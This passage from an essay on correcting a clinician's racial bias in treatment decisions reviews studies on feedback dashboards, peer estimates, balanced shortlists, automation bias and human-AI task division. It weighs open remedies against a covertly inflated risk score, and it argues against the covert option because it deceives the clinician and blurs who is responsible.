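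Newer work is at an early stage. Hamm, Gleason and colleagues (2025) developed a report for obstetric staff that shows each clinician's results by patient race (*An "Equity in Labor Outcomes Dashboard"*). Gleason, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) then piloted it with ten clinicians between September 2024 and February 2025 and offered them coaching (*Confronting Disparities*). The pilot was designed to test whether the report was practical and acceptable, and was far too small to detect an effect on disparities. In intensive care, the review *Interventions to improve racial and ethnic equity in critical care* found five studies on adult patients, four of which had not yet reported results.

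A personal record can also be unfair. The obstetric pilot attributed each birth to every clinician who attended it or wrote even one note during labour, so a haemorrhage could count against someone who had made none of the important decisions. A hospital that shows a clinician his record should let him dispute individual cases, which he also can't do if the record stays secret.

### Seeing what colleagues think

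Clinicians may correct themselves more readily after learning how other clinicians judge the same patient. In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (2021), Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues showed 840 clinicians a video of a patient with chest pain. An actor played the patient as either a white man or a Black woman, with the same script, symptoms and test results. Clinicians estimated the risk of a serious heart problem within 30 days and chose one of four treatments. The correct choice under current guidelines was to refer the patient to an emergency department.

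At first, 22% of clinicians correctly referred the white man and 14% correctly referred the Black woman. They then watched the video twice more and could change their answers. The disparity remained among those who worked alone. Among those who also saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues, correct referrals for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%, and the final difference between the two patients was not significant.

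The experiment was short and involved no real patients, and most clinicians still chose the wrong treatment at the end. The main analysis treated each of the seven rounds as a single observation, which is cautious but makes a remaining disparity harder to detect. So the claim that bias disappeared is less certain than the finding that treatment of the Black woman improved.

The clinicians' first answers also raise a problem for covert compensation. They judged the two patients' risk with about equal accuracy but recommended different treatments, as if they had read both patients as a 7 on the severity scale and treated only one. Raising the Black woman's score to 9 might have got her treated, but only by giving clinicians a false belief about her condition.

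### Shortlists in hiring

Employers can openly change which candidates a recruiter sees instead of changing what the recruiter learns about each one. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) varied the proportion of men and women on lists of candidates and asked people whom they would recommend. Balanced lists corrected the gender bias in some professions where one sex was scarce among the candidates, but had no effect in others where people persistently preferred one sex. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) simulated hiring on an online platform and found that rankings designed to give underrepresented candidates more exposure generally increased their chances of selection, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

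The approach in both experiments is limited because a recruiter who prefers men can still choose a man from a balanced list. But the lists contain only true information, and a company could announce how it compiles them.

Replacing a recruiter's judgement with an AI system's only helps if the system's judgement is better, and the system can also introduce a bias the recruiter didn't have. In a later study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this by asking 528 people to screen applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

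### Automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into weak and strong forms by how the user treats evidence against the system. In the weak form, the user doesn't look at readily available evidence. In the strong form, the user considers the evidence and follows the system anyway.

Deferring to automated advice can be dangerous. In an old flight-simulator study, an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of pilots did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

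Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as a kind of negligence and argue that strong automation bias also interferes with the user's autonomy. Someone who concludes that the system is wrong but follows it anyway may be acting on beliefs that they could easily recognise as inconsistent, and may become less able to revise their beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues think the strongest argument is that cultivating too much trust in systems makes people less able to see themselves as having the authority to decide. Professionals in high-stakes work also have a duty to use their own judgement, and deference can prevent them from fulfilling it.

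Jovchevski and colleagues don't object to all deference, since a system may be much more reliable than its users. But it is hard to tell reasonable deference from automation bias in the pathology experiment. They count only the 38 harmful changes as automation bias, although the experts may have been reasoning in the same way when they made the 29 helpful ones. A pathologist who defers to a generally accurate system in a difficult case and gets a wrong result may be unlucky rather than biased.

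One remedy is to make people think before they can use the advice, which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think*. Their designs made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who don't. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two more recent tools: "reflection machines", which prompt users to examine their reasons for a decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a recommendation.

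A false score depends on the clinician's trust, so these tools would work against it, as would the awareness that Article 14 requires. But making him write down his own estimate first would not necessarily cure his prejudice. If he writes 5 and the system then displays 7, he could become more attached to his 5. He would at least see the gap, and the system could then prompt him to explain it.

### Which decisions to hand to the system

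Even honest estimates don't always help experts. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions for some cases and patients' clinical histories for others. The histories improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based partly on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

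This is at least as good a reason to divide the work openly between people and the AI as to secretly exaggerate the AI's predictions, as in the experiments with overconfident advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing that division and tests it on online fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. Participants underused the predictions mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement, and showing them the predictions added very little to the benefit of automation.

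Fact-checking differs from medicine, where a clinician may notice at the bedside that a patient has improved since morning. The policy of automating confident cases also fits the clinician's case imperfectly. Suppose the system's estimates are usually within 1 point of a patient's true severity. It can be confident that a patient with an estimate of 8 needs treatment, but the clinician already treats her. It can be fairly confident about a patient at 7, whom he sends home. It can't be confident about a patient at 6, whom he also sends home, because her true severity might be 5. Automating the confident cases would therefore help only some of the patients he wrongly sends home, and someone else would have to review the rest.

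### Five open options for the patient at 7

The hospital could tell the clinician about his record, show an adjusted score beside the true one, bring in a second reader, adopt a rule that starts treatment automatically, or take the decision away from him. The last row of the table gives the covert adjustment for comparison.

| Option | What it does for the patient at 7 | What it costs the clinician |
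|---|---|---|
| Tell him his record | She gets treatment if he corrects himself by at least 1 point | Some discomfort, but no loss of control |
| Show 9 beside the true 7 | She gets treatment if he accepts the reason for the 9 | A reminder of his bias with each patient |
| Second reader for refusals | She gets treatment unless the reader shares his bias | The final say when he refuses treatment |
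| Rule that starts treatment at 6 | She gets treatment unless he stops it | He has to justify departing from the rule |
| Remove the decision | She gets treatment if the new decision-maker judges well | The whole decision |
| Covertly show 9 | She gets treatment if he reacts as forecast | The true estimate, and the chance to object |

Telling the doctor his record respects him most, because he still makes the decision and has the information to make it well. But a partial correction would help only some patients. If he adds back 1 of the 2 points, he treats the patient at 7 but still sends home the patient at 6. The trials with oncologists suggest that the hospital should remind him when he sees each patient instead of relying on a monthly report.

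The visible adjusted score is one such reminder, but it can lead to a double correction. If he has learned to stop taking off 2 points and then sees a patient with a true score of 4 and an adjusted score of 6, relying on the adjusted score would lead him to treat her needlessly. A safer display would show the true score and, when it is above the threshold, a note saying so and reminding him that he tends to read this group too low.

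A second reader can help even if the clinician doesn't change, but how much depends on who the reader is. If 30% of his colleagues share his bias and the hospital picks one at random for each refusal, the reviews would catch about 14 of every 20 patients he wrongly sends home. The hospital could do better by choosing readers whose records show no such gap, and by asking them to judge the patient before they learn what he decided. Reviews take up staff time and may delay treatment, but the clinician can explain his reasons to the reader, who might be persuaded when the clinician is right.

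The rule takes less time, because treatment begins without a meeting. If the patient has improved since her tests, the clinician can stop the treatment and record why. But he could also write "looks well" for every patient in the group, so someone would have to compare how often he stops treatment for each group. Bias can also enter before the rule applies. If the system calculates severity partly from symptoms that the clinician records, and he understates this group's pain, a patient who should score 7 may never reach the threshold of 6.

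A hospital can't assume that a uniform rule will produce equal care. In *Standardizing post‐cesarean analgesia regimens is insufficient at decreasing racial disparities* (2024), Sibbald, Godecker and colleagues compared pain management after caesareans at one American hospital before and after it introduced a standard protocol. They concluded that the protocol was not enough to reduce the disparities. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that hospitals should check the results after adopting a rule.

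Taking the decision away from the clinician is the most reliable way to protect the patient from his bias, but she also loses the benefit of what he knows about her. If software takes over, it may treat her even though her severity has fallen from 7 to 5 since the morning. A colleague who examines her could notice the improvement, so it would usually be better to give the decision to a person, at least in borderline cases. The hospital can also limit the restriction to this group of patients and return the decision to the clinician once his judgements improve.

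If software does decide, the hospital should say so. In *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from decision substitution, in which the system in effect makes the choice. They argue that presenting substitution as support makes it impossible to assign responsibility for the results. Covertly compensating for a clinician's bias is a clear example, because the clinician signs for a decision that the developer designed the display to produce.

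Openly taking the decision away from the clinician restricts him more than the hidden 2 points do, because with the false score he can still send anyone home. But it doesn't deceive him, and he can contest it. His bias weakens his claim to decide for patients but not his claim to honest information, so openly taking the decision away is easier to justify. The savings app is different because Ana's money is her own. The app can tell her about her habit or offer her an arrangement she is free to refuse.

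The hardest case for openness is the remote clinic where the clinician is the only doctor at night. No colleague can review his refusals there, but the hospital could adopt the rule with a standing order letting a nurse begin treating any patient who scores 6 or more. Secrecy would be necessary only if the treatment needed his cooperation at every step and he had ignored honest prompts, which is a much narrower case than a biased clinician in an ordinary hospital.

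Trying gentle methods one at a time can delay treatment, which a defender of secrecy might raise as an objection to correcting the clinician openly. If he wrongly sends home 5 patients a week and the hospital spends 8 weeks finding out that a report on his record changes nothing, 40 patients go without treatment. The hospital can instead combine the methods by having a second reader check his refusals from the first day, showing him his record in the same week, and ending the reviews if his own decisions improve.
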